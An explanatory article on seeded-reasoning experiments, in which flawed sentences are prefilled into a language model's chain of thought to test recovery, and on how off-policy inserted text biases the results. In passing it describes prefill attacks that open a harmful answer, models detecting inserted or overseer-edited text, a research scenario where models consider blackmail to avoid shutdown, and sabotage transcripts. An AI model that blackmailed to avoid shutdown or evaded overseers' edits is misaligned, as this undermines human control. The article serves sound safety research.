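# How inserted text can distort experiments on whether language models recover from bad reasoning

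## What a seeded-reasoning experiment measures

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this reasoning the chain of thought. Safety researchers want to know whether a model whose reasoning starts badly corrects the flaw and still reaches a sound answer, or carries the flaw through to its answer. In a seeded-reasoning experiment, a researcher inserts a flawed sentence (the seed) into the chain of thought as if the model had written it, lets the model continue, and counts how often the answer is still sound.

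Most of the difficulty in this design comes from the seed, the text inserted into the model's reasoning. The seed is often a sentence the model would not have written, so the count of recoveries may mostly reflect how the model treats odd text rather than how it handles its own mistakes.

### How a model writes its reasoning

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. The software draws one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, which becomes the input for the next step. The model cannot delete anything, so if an early sentence is wrong, it can only write something like "wait, that's wrong" and continue from there.

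An early token can largely determine a model's answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking who the current British head of state is. The model may well answer Queen Elizabeth if its reasoning begins by stating that the year is 2021, and King Charles if it states 2024. The paper adds that a person who says "hole" instead of "hotel" while telling a story is unlikely to change the plot to fit the slip, whereas a model might.

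Because a model's reasoning is sampled at random, the same question yields different chains and sometimes different answers, so one chain is weak evidence of what the model tends to do. Experimenters therefore stop a chain at a chosen point and sample many continuations from it, each of which completes the reasoning and gives an answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, sampled 100 at every sentence of the mathematical reasoning they studied. In one of their chains, the model recovered from a mistake of its own, which is the natural event that seeded experiments try to imitate. The question was how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by reasoning towards 20, which is wrong, and the share of continuations that ended correctly fell steadily over sentences 6 to 12. At sentence 13 the model turned to converting the number to decimal first,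 the share rose sharply, and the chain ended at the correct answer, 19. Inserting a bad start is useful because a researcher could wait a long time for the model to produce a particular one on a particular question.

### Putting words in the model's turn

Chat software divides a conversation into the user's turns and the model's turns. A prefill is text that someone places in the model's turn, and the model continues from where that text ends. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*, a guide for developers, presents prefills as an everyday tool for controlling the output format or keeping a character consistent in role-play. Experimenters also use prefills to insert a seed.

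The seed can go in several places. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, put text into the model's reasoning, the opening of its visible answer, or an earlier turn they made up entirely. In one of their questions, the model must choose between indie and blockbuster games. Claude Opus 4.5 normally picks indie games. In the reasoning version, the reasoning starts with praise for the scale and polish of blockbusters, then reverses with "Actually though, wait" and settles on indie games.

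Some models do not allow a prefill. Anthropic's guide ruled it out for extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons at length before answering. Claude models from 4.6 onwards do not support it at all, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog from the software vendor Agno. When a closed model did not allow text to be inserted in its reasoning, Wang and colleagues opened an imitation reasoning block in the visible reply. Readers judging such a result need to know which method was used, because reasoning that a model writes in its visible reply may not behave like the reasoning it writes beforehand.

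### A nurse, a wrong dose and a seed

This example and its numbers are invented. A nurse finds that a colleague gave a patient a wrong but harmless dose, and asks a model whether she may leave the error out of the record. The experimenter samples 100 chains of thought with nothing inserted, and 90 of them end in "record it". The experimenter then starts the chain of thought with the seed "Since no one was hurt, leaving it out is the kinder choice" and samples 100 continuations. A human or model judge marks each ending.

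The experimenter has to decide beforehand which answer counts as sound. In arithmetic, the question determines the correct answer, but here the experimenter has to argue for one. The argument is that whoever treats the patient next, or looks for a pattern in the ward's errors, needs the entry whether or not this dose did harm. A reader who isn't convinced has no reason to accept the count.

The experiment also needs a rule for scoring hedged endings, such as "tell the ward manager and let her decide". Wang and colleagues asked about matters of taste, which have no right answer, so they scored resistance, meaning whether the continuation moves away from the position that the prefill implies. They counted hedging as resistance. The ward-manager answer would pass under that rule because it backs off from leaving the dose out, even though it is not the sound conclusion.

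### The recovery rate and its baseline

The recovery rate is the share of continuations from a flawed seed that still end in the sound conclusion:

recovery rate = sound endings ÷ continuations sampled from the seed

Suppose 70 of the nurse's 100 seeded continuations end in "record it". The recovery rate is 70%, and on its own that figure means very little. Against the unseeded 90%, the seed cost 20 percentage points. Had the unseeded rate been 70%, the seed would have changed nothing in the total, and there would have been nothing to recover from. Had it been 50%, the flawed sentence would have pushed the model towards the sound answer, perhaps by provoking a rebuttal. The informative quantity is the difference:

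cost of the seed = unseeded rate − recovery rate = 90 − 70 = 20 points

The rates with and without the seed must be measured from the same point in the reasoning. If the experimenter inserts the seed after the model has written three sentences, the unseeded continuations must also begin after those three sentences, because the sentences may already have made one answer more likely.

Researchers choose their questions with this baseline in mind. Wang and colleagues gave the model seven paraphrases of each question and kept only the questions on which it chose the same option every time. This sets the baseline near 100%, so they can attribute most changes in the model's answers to the inserted text. Bogdan and colleagues instead chose problems that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so that the rate could either rise or fall.

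Moral questions mostly seem to resemble the stable kind. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) collected verdicts from five models on 100 scenarios, with three samples for each model and setting. The yes-or-no verdict varied between samples on at most seven scenarios in any setting. If every scenario had behaved like the nurse's, with a 90% rate, the verdict would have varied on about 27. Some of the models ran with sampling randomness set to zero, which hides variation, but a 90% baseline is still probably less stable than is typical for a current model.

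### Three kinds of ending

A recovery rate counts both explicit corrections and silent returns to the model's usual answer. Suppose the inserted text argues that a nurse should leave a dose out of a patient's record as a kindness to a colleague. In an explicit correction, the model writes that kindness is no reason to leave a gap in the record, then advises the nurse to record the dose. In a silent return, the model goes straight on to hospital policy and the patient's next doctor, never mentions kindness again, and still advises the nurse to record the dose.

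Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, made the same distinction in mathematical word problems. They took valid, correct chains of reasoning, changed a number (by no more than three in most conditions), and let the model finish. They called a recovery "faithful" if the model explicitly identified the error, and "unfaithful" if it reached the right answer without any mention of an error. They sorted the transcripts by hand because they could not build an accurate enough automatic labeller. They ran the models with zero randomness and generated one continuation per question, so their rates are shares of questions, not shares of many continuations from a single seed.

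Silent return to the baseline answer is hard to interpret because the transcript can look the same whether the model considered the seed and rejected it or the seed had no influence at all. Explicit correction is clearer evidence, but it is easy to confuse with detection, in which the model says that somebody inserted part of its text. A model can call an argument bad without saying that someone else wrote it, and Wang and colleagues found that models often return to their baseline answer without flagging the insertion.

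Some continuations that do not recover repeat the seed. Others defend it with arguments it did not contain, such as that the patient is well, that an entry might start a disciplinary process out of proportion to the slip, and that the nurse can speak to her colleague privately and watch for a repeat. This second failure is more worrying because a person checking the chain would see an orderly argument and very little sign that one planted sentence had set its direction. Scoring only the verdict also loses information about the reasoning. In all five of Madur's models, switching on the reasoning mode changed the ethical framework that the model named more often than it changed the verdict. A seed could plausibly do something similar, changing the grounds for "record it" without changing the recovery rate.

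### On-policy and off-policy text

In machine learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action. For a language model, the action is the next token, and the policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) calls an inserted sentence on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it from the preceding reasoning, and off-policy otherwise. Its examples of off-policy sentences are one written by hand and one taken from a different context.

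Macar and colleagues count a sentence as off-policy if it comes from another chain, even when the same model wrote it. In the nurse's case, ten unseeded chains ended in leaving the dose out, and some of them may well contain a sentence close to the seed. That sentence is on-policy where the model wrote it, but it could easily be off-policy if moved to the start of a new chain, where the model might normally begin by going over the facts.

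"Plausibly" has no exact cutoff, but Bigelow and colleagues set one for their purposes by considering only alternative tokens to which the model gave at least a 5% probability. In one of their examples, Billy wakes up in a hotel or in a spaceship. Forcing the word "coconut" into that slot could also change the story's course, but they set such cases aside because they wanted to study the forks a model is likely to encounter. The distinction also matches a measurable difference in models' behaviour: in *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that models continue their own text with more confidence than text from another model.

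Unfortunately, the questions with the steadiest baselines are likely to need the seeds least like the model's own writing. If a model almost never advises leaving the dose out, it probably seldom writes a sentence arguing for that.

Suppose the recovery rate in the nurse's case is 88%, almost the same as the unseeded figure. Three explanations could account for this. The model may have taken up the bad argument and then reasoned its way out of it. The inserted sentence may have fit so poorly that the model ignored it and wrote what it would have written anyway. Or the sentence may have been odd enough to trigger checking that a more natural mistake would not have. The high rate may therefore reflect only the seed's poor fit. The experiment has not tested whether the model recovers from a bad start of its own, which would follow sentences that made it seem reasonable.

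### Where the method came from

Researchers first used seeded reasoning to test something other than recovery. In *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought* (April 2023), Gao took correct chains of thought for school-level word problems, shifted one randomly chosen number by up to three, discarded everything after it and had the model regenerate the rest. Three months later, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues applied the approach systematically to eight multiple-choice tasks. They replaced one sentence of a chain with a mistaken version, had the model continue from there and give a final answer, and compared that answer with the original answer.

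In the worked example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. The altered sentence replaces 24% with 20%. The model then calculates 6%, which is not one of the answer options, and picks 4.67%.

Lanham and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. If the answer stayed the same after a mistake was inserted, they treated this as a bad sign, because it suggested that the model had reached its answer without relying on the reasoning. A study of recovery treats the same result as a success. Counting how often the answer stays the same is not enough to determine which interpretation is right.

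A separate model, one without the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, wrote the mistakes used in this experiment. Macar and colleagues later cited the work as an example of handwritten edits, but the mistakes were not written by hand. At least 80% of the faulty sentences looked like plausible mistakes. Some may have been errors that the tested model could have made itself, but looking plausible to a human reader does not establish that.

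The concern about foreign text is about as old as the method. Gao listed as a limitation that wrong numbers move the model out of distribution, away from the sort of text it usually handles, so its behaviour may be less representative. Gao also suggested typo correction as one possible explanation of the results. A commenter on the post elaborated that the model treats the unexpected number as a typo and continues with the number it expected. Macar and colleagues gave the objection its present form in October 2025. They argued that off-policy edits can trigger error correction and so understate or distort a sentence's effect, and they supported this by comparing inserted sentences with ones resampled from the model itself.

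## Working out how inserted text can bias the result

If a model's weights and sampling settings stay fixed, the probabilities of its continuations depend only on the tokens in its context. The model has no record of which tokens it generated and which ones somebody inserted. Suppose the nurse's model writes "Since no one was hurt, leaving it out is the kinder choice" in one chain, and an experimenter types the same words at the same point in an identical chain. The recovery rates from the two chains will differ only by sampling noise.

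A model can only infer an insertion from the text itself, for instance because a sentence clashes with what it was about to write. G. and Lindsey used short openings such as "Haggis is". The model would have written that opening itself after the prompt "Describe haggis", but after "Think of a food" the same words usually clash with a topic it had in effect already settled on. If the model happens to sample a very unlikely sentence itself, it continues from that sentence exactly as it would if someone else had typed it.

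So inserting text does no harm in itself. The confound comes from which texts the experimenter chooses to study.

### When the same words are not the same input

The argument above is about tokens, but experimenters usually work with text, and the same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which is about software for training agents, gives the example of "having". A model might sample it as "h" and "aving", but the software might split it into "hav" and "ing" when it reads the text back in. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) reports that models only partly learn to treat such variants alike.

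Re-tokenization probably matters little for a seed made of whole sentences. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, converted sampled completions to text and back to tokens. This changed up to 5.2% of the completions but at most 0.08% of the tokens.

A seed that stops in the middle of a word is riskier. *SuperBPE* (2025) explains that if the tokenizer normally joins two pieces of text into one token, the second piece never followed the first as a separate token in training, so the model is unlikely to complete the word naturally. A seed that ends in a space can cause the same problem, because many vocabularies attach the space to the start of the next word. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) reports that larger models are often affected as much as smaller ones, or more. One remedy, token healing, removes the last token of the inserted text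 and has the model generate that part again, with the constraint that the new text must match the removed characters. It removes only one token, which is not always enough.

Formatting can also differ without anyone noticing. Wang and colleagues found that Inspect, a framework for running evaluations, had added hidden tags to some of GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them from a log. The tags appeared only in the raw requests, not in the transcript viewer. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence that it had not written the messages, and on one set of chat transcripts, removing them shifted its answers about authorship by 24 percentage points. Markers that should be there can also be lost. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes how a reserved control token that leaks into the text comes back as a string of ordinary tokens.

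Missing reasoning makes a larger difference. Chat software may remove the model's earlier reasoning when it sends a conversation back for another turn. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on training software, lists this among several such changes. Suppose the model reasoned for three paragraphs before advising the nurse to leave the dose out. If the experimenter replays only the advice, the context contains the recommendation but not the reasoning that supported it. The model wrote the advice, but it might never have done so in this context.

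Experimenters can avoid most of these problems by saving the token IDs the model sampled, inserting those instead of text, and checking the raw request. Providers of closed models often don't give the access this requires.

### The quantity wanted and the quantity measured

Let a flawed start, *s*, be everything in the chain of thought up to and including the flawed sentence, and let r(s) be the recovery rate from that start. Let p(s) be the share of the model's own flawed starts that are *s*, and q(s) the share of the experimenter's seeded starts that are *s*. Then:

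target = Σ p(s) × r(s)

measured = Σ q(s) × r(s)

bias = measured − target = Σ [q(s) − p(s)] × r(s)

The same r(s) appears in both averages because recovery depends only on the text, so the bias comes entirely from the difference between p and q. The bias disappears if the experimenter's starts occur in the same proportions as the model's own, or if the model recovers equally often from every flawed start.

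Some invented numbers for the nurse's case show how large the bias can be. Suppose the model produces just three flawed starts.

| Flawed sentence | Share of the model's own flawed starts | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| "An entry would only worry the family." | 60% | 40% |
| "She could lose her job over one slip." | 30% | 50% |
| "Nobody is ever going to check." | 10% | 90% |

The target is 0.6 × 40% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.1 × 90% = 48%. An experimenter who uses only the third sentence measures 90%, a bias of 42 points. Sampling 10,000 continuations instead of 100 would make the 90% estimate more precise but no closer to 48%. Even using all three sentences equally often gives 60%, although the model could have written each one.

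Experiments on human readers can also give different results for different collections of texts. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *Text-Transport*, studied which features of a comment make people see it as hateful. Internet slang had no significant effect in comments from Reddit, but when they adjusted the estimate to represent comments from Gab, another social media site, slang made comments seem less hateful.

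### How the bias arises, and in which direction

**The model disowns the inserted text.** It treats the earlier text as someone else's, explicitly or implicitly, and starts again. This makes the measured recovery rate too high, because a model would rarely disown a mistake it had made itself. In the main tests by Wang and colleagues, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged text that nobody had tampered with.

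**The model ignores inserted text that doesn't fit.** The experimenter then counts a recovery even though the model has corrected nothing. Macar and colleagues saw models ignore insertions in a scenario where models consider blackmail to avoid being shut down. They inserted short sentences meant to discourage the blackmail, such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this." A judge model found no effect on the text immediately after the insertion in 24.5% of cases when the sentence was handwritten, and in 11.4% when they had resampled it from the model at that point.

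Those insertions pushed bad reasoning in a good direction, so a model that ignored them kept reasoning badly. In a recovery experiment, a model that ignores the seed continues with its usual, mostly sound reasoning. In both designs, ignoring the inserted text moves the result towards the rate without a seed, which normally raises the measured rate of recovery. How often models ignore inserted text seems to depend on the task. In mathematics problems, the judge found no effect for 9.2% of the handwritten sentences and 32.3% of the resampled ones, the opposite pattern from the blackmail result. The judge also looked at only 128 characters on either side of the insertion, so it could have missed later effects.

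**The inserted text is stronger or cruder than the model's own mistakes.** A polished argument for leaving the dose out may persuade the model more than its own half-formed thought would, which makes the measured recovery rate too low. A blunt "nobody is ever going to check" is easier to reject, which makes the rate too high.

Reasonable quality checks can make inserted text less subtle. Wang and colleagues discarded any text from which another model could not predict the intended choice. They needed this check to know which choice each text favored, but it removes the ambiguous openings that a model may well write for itself.

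Natural flaws can also be spread over many sentences. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then placed longer and longer portions of each chain after the same question without the hint. The share of continuations giving the wrong answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible for the change, so a one-sentence seed imitates this kind of error poorly.

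G. and Lindsey found that unfamiliar text makes a model's later reasoning less certain, which could move the recovery rate either way. If there are only two possible endings, extra randomness will tend to pull the rate towards 50%, so a true rate of 80% would be underestimated and a true rate of 20% overestimated. This may not always happen, because a model can be less certain of its next word but just as certain of its verdict.

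**The model rejects the content because it conflicts with its trained values.** This is genuine recovery, which these experiments are meant to detect. Wang and colleagues ran a version of their test on 331 questions about ethics and the model's own conduct. When they inserted reasoning that opposed Claude Opus 4.5's usual answer, the model moved away from the inserted position 86.8% of the time, compared with 48.7% on everyday preferences. Its accuracy at telling whether text had been inserted fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, where 50% is chance. In one case, an inserted answer said it was morally wrong to wake a niece for school because it disturbed her sleep. The model treated the bad argument as its own mistake, reversing the verdict and adding that its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

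Such a result can still mislead if the inserted text is more objectionable than anything the model would write. The model does recover, but from worse flaws than its own reasoning would contain.

Several of these effects can occur in one experiment and partly cancel out, so a plausible recovery rate is no evidence that the bias is small. But disavowed and ignored seeds both raise the rate. A low rate from handwritten seeds is therefore fairly good evidence that the model recovers poorly from its own bad reasoning, provided the seeds were not better argued than that reasoning would be. A high rate is much weaker evidence that the model recovers well.

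Comparing models does not remove the bias either, because the bias can differ between models. Wang and colleagues had models take over partway through transcripts, written by another model, in which an AI agent was doing things like sabotaging research. Claude 3 Haiku avoided continuing the misconduct about 58% of the time, and the much newer Claude 4.5 Haiku about 92%. The newer model may be better behaved, but it may also be better at noticing that it did not write the transcript, a possible explanation that Wang and colleagues list.

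### Why reweighting does not repair handwritten seeds

Importance sampling is a standard statistical method for estimating an average over one distribution from samples of another. It weights each sample by its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the distribution it came from. Here the weight would be p(s)/q(s), so seeds the model would rarely write would count for little. Lin and colleagues used this method to adjust their Reddit estimates to represent Gab.

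With handwritten seeds, the first obstacle is that nobody knows q(s), the probability that this experimenter would have written this particular sentence. The larger obstacle is the size of the weights. Take a seed of 40 tokens, each on average 2 nats less likely than the tokens of the model's own text. The log-probabilities add up across the seed:

40 tokens × 2 nats = 80 nats

e^80 ≈ 5.5 × 10^34

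The model's own text is therefore about 10^34 times as likely as the seed, so the seed has essentially no effect on any average that includes both.

Rescaling the weights of the handwritten seeds so that they sum to one doesn't solve this. If the log-probabilities of two 40-token seeds differ by only a quarter of a nat per token, they differ by 10 nats in total, so one seed gets about 22,000 times the weight of the other. An average over 50 seeds can easily be dominated by the recovery rate from the seed with the highest probability under the model, and that seed may still be nothing like the model's own mistakes.

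Using more seeds would help only in theory. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that, under fairly general conditions, the number of samples needed is roughly e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/q) over samples from the target distribution. If the model's typical flawed starts are 80 nats less likely under the experimenter's way of writing than under the model, D is about 80 and the experimenter needs about 10^34 seeds. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) uses the same result as the critical threshold for simulating rare events. Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn that the spread of the weighted samples is an unreliable sign of whether there are enough, because the estimate can look stable when the samples that would change it have never come up.

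Averaging over tokens instead of adding turns a weight of e^80 into e^2, or about 7, but the result no longer estimates the target, even though it looks reasonable. Researchers who train models on text from another source face a related difficulty. *Thinking Seeds* (2026) points out that correcting the probability of each token leaves the preceding context uncorrected, and that the mismatch can build up over those earlier tokens.

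Lin and colleagues ran into this instability when one version of their method took its weights from a language model's probabilities for whole texts. Those probabilities were tiny, so dividing one by another turned small differences into huge ones. On the hate-speech data, this version had a larger error than a simple baseline without weights (0.94 against 0.35 on their scale). Another version, which trained a classifier to tell the two sites' comments apart, had an error of 0.26, but the two collections had a lot in common. Lin and colleagues note that the method needs every text that could occur in the target collection to be possible in the source, and they doubt that it would work with technical manuals as the source and Shakespeare as the target. For the same reason, weighting the mistakes an experimenter inserts cannot account for mistakes the experimenter would never think of writing.

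Reweighting can work when the gap is small. Suppose 40-token seeds come from a slightly different version of the same model, and D is 0.1 nats per token. The total is then 4 nats, so reweighting needs on the order of e^4, or about 55, seeds, and an experimenter can sample several hundred.

Choosing more probable handwritten seeds is no substitute for this. Macar and colleagues had an AI agent write sentences while it could see the model's token probabilities, but these sentences still had less effect than ones resampled from the model. A fairly probable sentence can still be unrepresentative of the flaws the model produces. Drawing the seeds from the model is a more direct solution, but it works only on questions where the model sometimes goes wrong.

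### When inserted text is the right test

Whether inserted text biases the result depends on the research question. Sometimes a researcher wants to know how a model handles text that outsiders insert in practice. An attacker may start the model's reply with the opening of a harmful answer, hoping the model will continue it. An agent may take over a half-finished task from a different model. In AI control, where developers try to use a model safely without trusting it, the overseers may edit or replace some of the model's output. In these cases the researcher wants to measure the model's average behavior over the texts that outsiders insert, so how it handles its own mistakes is irrelevant. If the model disavows an attacker's text and refuses to continue, that counts as a real success.

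The seeds still have to resemble what an outside attacker would use. Attackers try many openings and keep the ones that work, so a few mild sentences written by a researcher would probably make the model look safer than it is. Seeds sampled from the model itself would also be wrong here because they don't resemble an attacker's text, just as handwritten seeds don't resemble the model's own mistakes.

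Handwritten seeds are also enough to show that a model can behave in a certain way. If a model advises the nurse to hide the error in 80 of 100 continuations of one inserted sentence, the experimenter has shown that the model can be led to give that advice, even if it was very unlikely to write the sentence itself. To estimate how often the model gives such advice in ordinary use, the experimenter would also need to know how often sentences like that occur.

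## Using hand-written or borrowed seeds

An experimenter who doesn't sample the seed from the tested model for the question at hand usually gets it from a person, another model, a rule that alters a correct chain of thought, or a chain that the tested model wrote for a different question. Each source makes part of the experiment easier to control, but can easily produce text that the tested model would not have written at that point.

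### Where the seed comes from

A hand-written sentence gives the most control over content. In the nurse's case, the experimenter can insert exactly one bad argument at a chosen place and use the same words with every model. But the experimenter may not know what the model's own bad arguments look like.

Another model can write thousands of seeds with little effort. A weaker model from the same family as the tested model makes real mistakes in a similar style, though they may be ones the tested model no longer makes. If a strong model is told to write mistakes, it imitates them rather than making real ones.

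A rule-based change, such as turning a 7 into an 8 in a correct chain, keeps everything before the change on-policy. The method suits arithmetic, but moral reasoning has few parts that a rule can change neatly. For example, replacing "must" with "need not" in "the nurse must record the dose" leaves all the earlier sentences supporting the opposite conclusion.

A passage borrowed from another of the model's own reasoning chains has the right style because the model wrote it. But it may not fit the new context. For example, it may answer a different question or mention a patient who doesn't appear in the new prompt.

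### Changing numbers in correct chains

Yee and colleagues altered numbers in correct solutions to word problems and compared how often GPT-4 recovered from three kinds of error. A copying error changes a number that has already appeared correctly, for example in the question. A calculation error changes a result where it first appears. A propagated error changes a result both where it first appears and at a later mention. GPT-4 recovered most often from copying errors, where it could look up the right value, and least often from propagated errors, where the altered solution repeated the wrong one.

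Two further tests, on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, are more directly relevant to off-policy text. All three models recovered more often when the altered number was 101 too high than when it was 1 too high. The larger error is easier to notice, but the model is also less likely to write it, so we can't tell from this result which explanation is right.

Yee and colleagues replaced ten non-numerical characters in the text before the error. The arithmetic and the error stayed the same, but all three models recovered more often. Explicitly telling the models to notice and fix mistakes had a weaker effect. Yee and colleagues' explanation is that messy text leads a model to expect errors.

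The position of an inserted error also affects recovery. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) inserted numeric and symbolic errors at different steps of correct chains. They found that late errors spoiled the final answer more often than early ones, contrary to the common belief that early errors do the most damage because later steps build on them. They suggest that the model becomes committed to its line of reasoning. A late error also leaves fewer steps in which to catch it, which may contribute. If oddness alone drove recovery, late errors should have been easier to recover from, because a wrong number near the end of a derivation probably clashes with more of the preceding text than one near the start. An experimenter comparing two sorts of seed should therefore insert both at the same point.

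### Inserting a whole line of thought

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted much longer passages into the reasoning of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took their questions from mathematics, science and coding tests.

| Inserted passage | How Yang and colleagues made it |
|---|---|
| Rambling with no content | By hand, from filler phrases common in the models' reasoning |
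| Solution to an unrelated question | Moved from a chain that a model of the same family wrote for that question |
| Solution to a slightly different question | Another model altered the question, and models of the same family solved the altered version |
| Wrong solution to the right question | Sampled from an error-prone 1.5-billion-parameter model of the same family |

The researchers left the reasoning block open after the passage so that the model could change course. Accuracy fell with every type of passage, and in the worst case the model lost 92% of its original accuracy. Yet when the researchers asked models whether the same passages were helpful, most could recognise every unhelpful type except wrong solutions. So a model that failed to recover from an irrelevant passage could usually tell that the passage was irrelevant.

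Larger models did worse than smaller ones when the inserted text was only the first tenth of an irrelevant passage. The smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures and found that in 28 it carried on with the inserted topic. In 29 of the 30, it stopped at least once to re-examine its reasoning, but it checked the details of the wrong problem.

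These irrelevant passages are about as off-policy as a seed can be. One example inserts reasoning about photosynthesis after a question about a polynomial. A model would almost never start that way, so the result is very weak evidence about how it handles its own mistakes. It does show that foreign text doesn't always raise the recovery rate. Models ignore some odd insertions, but a long passage can also lead them far from the question.

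The wrong solutions are closer to natural errors, but they came from a much weaker model, which the researchers sampled at high randomness to get more mistakes. The solutions also ran to a final answer, after which a model would normally stop. Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points after complete wrong solutions and complete solutions to the altered question. Accuracy still reached only about half the normal level at best, so the model's tendency to stop explains only part of the loss.

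Yang and colleagues considered looking for mistakes in unedited reasoning and checking how often models recovered from them. They decided against it because such mistakes are hard to find and even to define, and argued that inserting mistakes is a simpler way to answer the same question. That is true only if models recover equally well from inserted and natural mistakes, which their experiment did not test.

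### The same error in the model's turn and the user's turn

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to fix it, or because it has that knowledge but doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these causes by placing the same error either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. For example, when "The answer is 3" is inserted into a model's reply to a question about 1 + 1, the model may end its turn there, though it corrects the same sentence in a user's message.

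Tsui's measure compares the share of correct final answers in the two positions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with it in the user's turn)

A value of 0 means position makes no difference, and 1 means the model never corrects the error in its own turn. The average across 14 open models running without a reasoning mode was 64.5%. The table gives their average accuracy, including when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error.

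| Source of the error | Model's turn | User's turn | Model's turn plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple rule, on trivial questions | 50% | 91% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1, on school word problems | 18% | 88% | 80% |
| Real mistakes by a language model, on harder mathematics | 20% | 62% | 50% |

The seed has the same wording in the user's turn and the model's, but it is more surprising in the model's, because users get sums wrong and a model would hardly ever write that 1 + 1 is 3. The comparison therefore doesn't keep the seed equally on-policy. But if the seed's oddness mainly triggered extra checking, models should have corrected it more often in their own turn, and they corrected it less often.

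A better explanation for the low rate is that these models rarely revisit what they have already written. Tsui found that typical training conversations for such models contain almost no words like "wait" or "however" that mark a correction. Training one of the models on 5,306 examples of longer reasoning reduced its blind spot by 76%. Models already trained to reason showed little or no blind spot.

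Tsui argues that off-policy errors are essential to this design because a model that fails to fix its own error may not know the right answer, whereas a model that corrects the error in the user's message does. This is a good argument for the question Tsui asked. But the 64.5% figure is not an estimate of how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use, as Tsui acknowledges.

A smaller test suggests that models can find their own errors much harder to correct than borrowed ones. Tsui took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own errors in the user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the data. Llama 3.1 8B corrected about 10% of its own errors on one set of mathematics problems, but 65% of the errors GPT-4.1 had written for school word problems. The problems were not equally hard,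 and a model's own errors come from questions it finds difficult. But when Tsui left out the two hardest groups of problems, Llama still corrected only 12% of its own errors.

This test can't measure how often the model recovers from natural errors either. It included only errors that the model had failed to correct, so the recovery rate in the model's own turn is zero by construction. Estimating the real rate would require sampling new continuations from the point of each error.

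### Right answers after wrong reasoning

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write the start of a chain of thought that stops immediately after an arithmetic mistake. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Janet eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The seed gives 3 + 4 as 6. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 continued from there and concluded in its reasoning that she makes $20. Its visible answer then gave 3 + 4 as 7 and the correct total of $18.

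In the R1 models, 55% to 78% of the word problems ended with a correct answer even though the reasoning stayed wrong. Phan and colleagues call this "hidden self-correction". The R1 models corrected the mistake within the reasoning in under 6% of cases, while Qwen3-4B did so in 42.7%.

They also ran the same models on the original problems with nothing inserted. The right-hand column below shows the fraction of chains with wrong reasoning that still ended in a correct answer.

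| Model | Inserted error: correct answer after wrong reasoning, as a share of all problems | No insertion: correct answer, as a share of chains with wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| R1 8B | 55% | 11% |
| R1 14B | 77% | 7% |
| R1 32B | 74% | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20% | 5% |

The denominators differ, but counting only chains with wrong reasoning in the left-hand column would widen the gap. Phan and colleagues say that the behaviour almost disappears in natural chains. Reporting only the left-hand column would greatly overstate how often these models reach a correct answer despite their own bad reasoning.

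However, the gap doesn't cleanly measure the bias from off-policy text. GPT-5 inserted a slip into every problem, including the many that the model finds easy, whereas natural wrong reasoning comes mainly from problems the model finds hard. Some of the percentages in the right-hand column are based on only a few correct answers. That column also leaves out any chain in which the model made a slip and fixed it before its reasoning ended, because those chains counted as correct.

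Phan and colleagues tested two other explanations for the silent recoveries. The first was that models had memorised the answers to public test questions, but the effect also appeared on new, unpublished ones. The second was that models ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again. When the researchers hid the question, the R1 models still reached the right answer in 41% to 67% of cases, which rules out solving the problem from the question alone. But in the published example, the reasoning still contains the numbers 16, 3 and 4, and the model could redo the sum from those without detecting a mistake.

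The researchers then looked for signs of error detection in the models' internal activity. They subtracted the average activity in ordinary runs from the average in runs that recovered from an inserted error, and called the difference a critique vector. Only the recovered runs contained inserted text, so the vector could partly represent a reaction to foreign text. Two findings suggest that it also represents something else. Recovered runs differed from unrecovered ones, although both contained inserted errors, and adding the vector to a model's activity made the model better at finding human-labelled mistakes in mathematical solutions. Neither finding shows that models handle their own errors the way they handle inserted ones.

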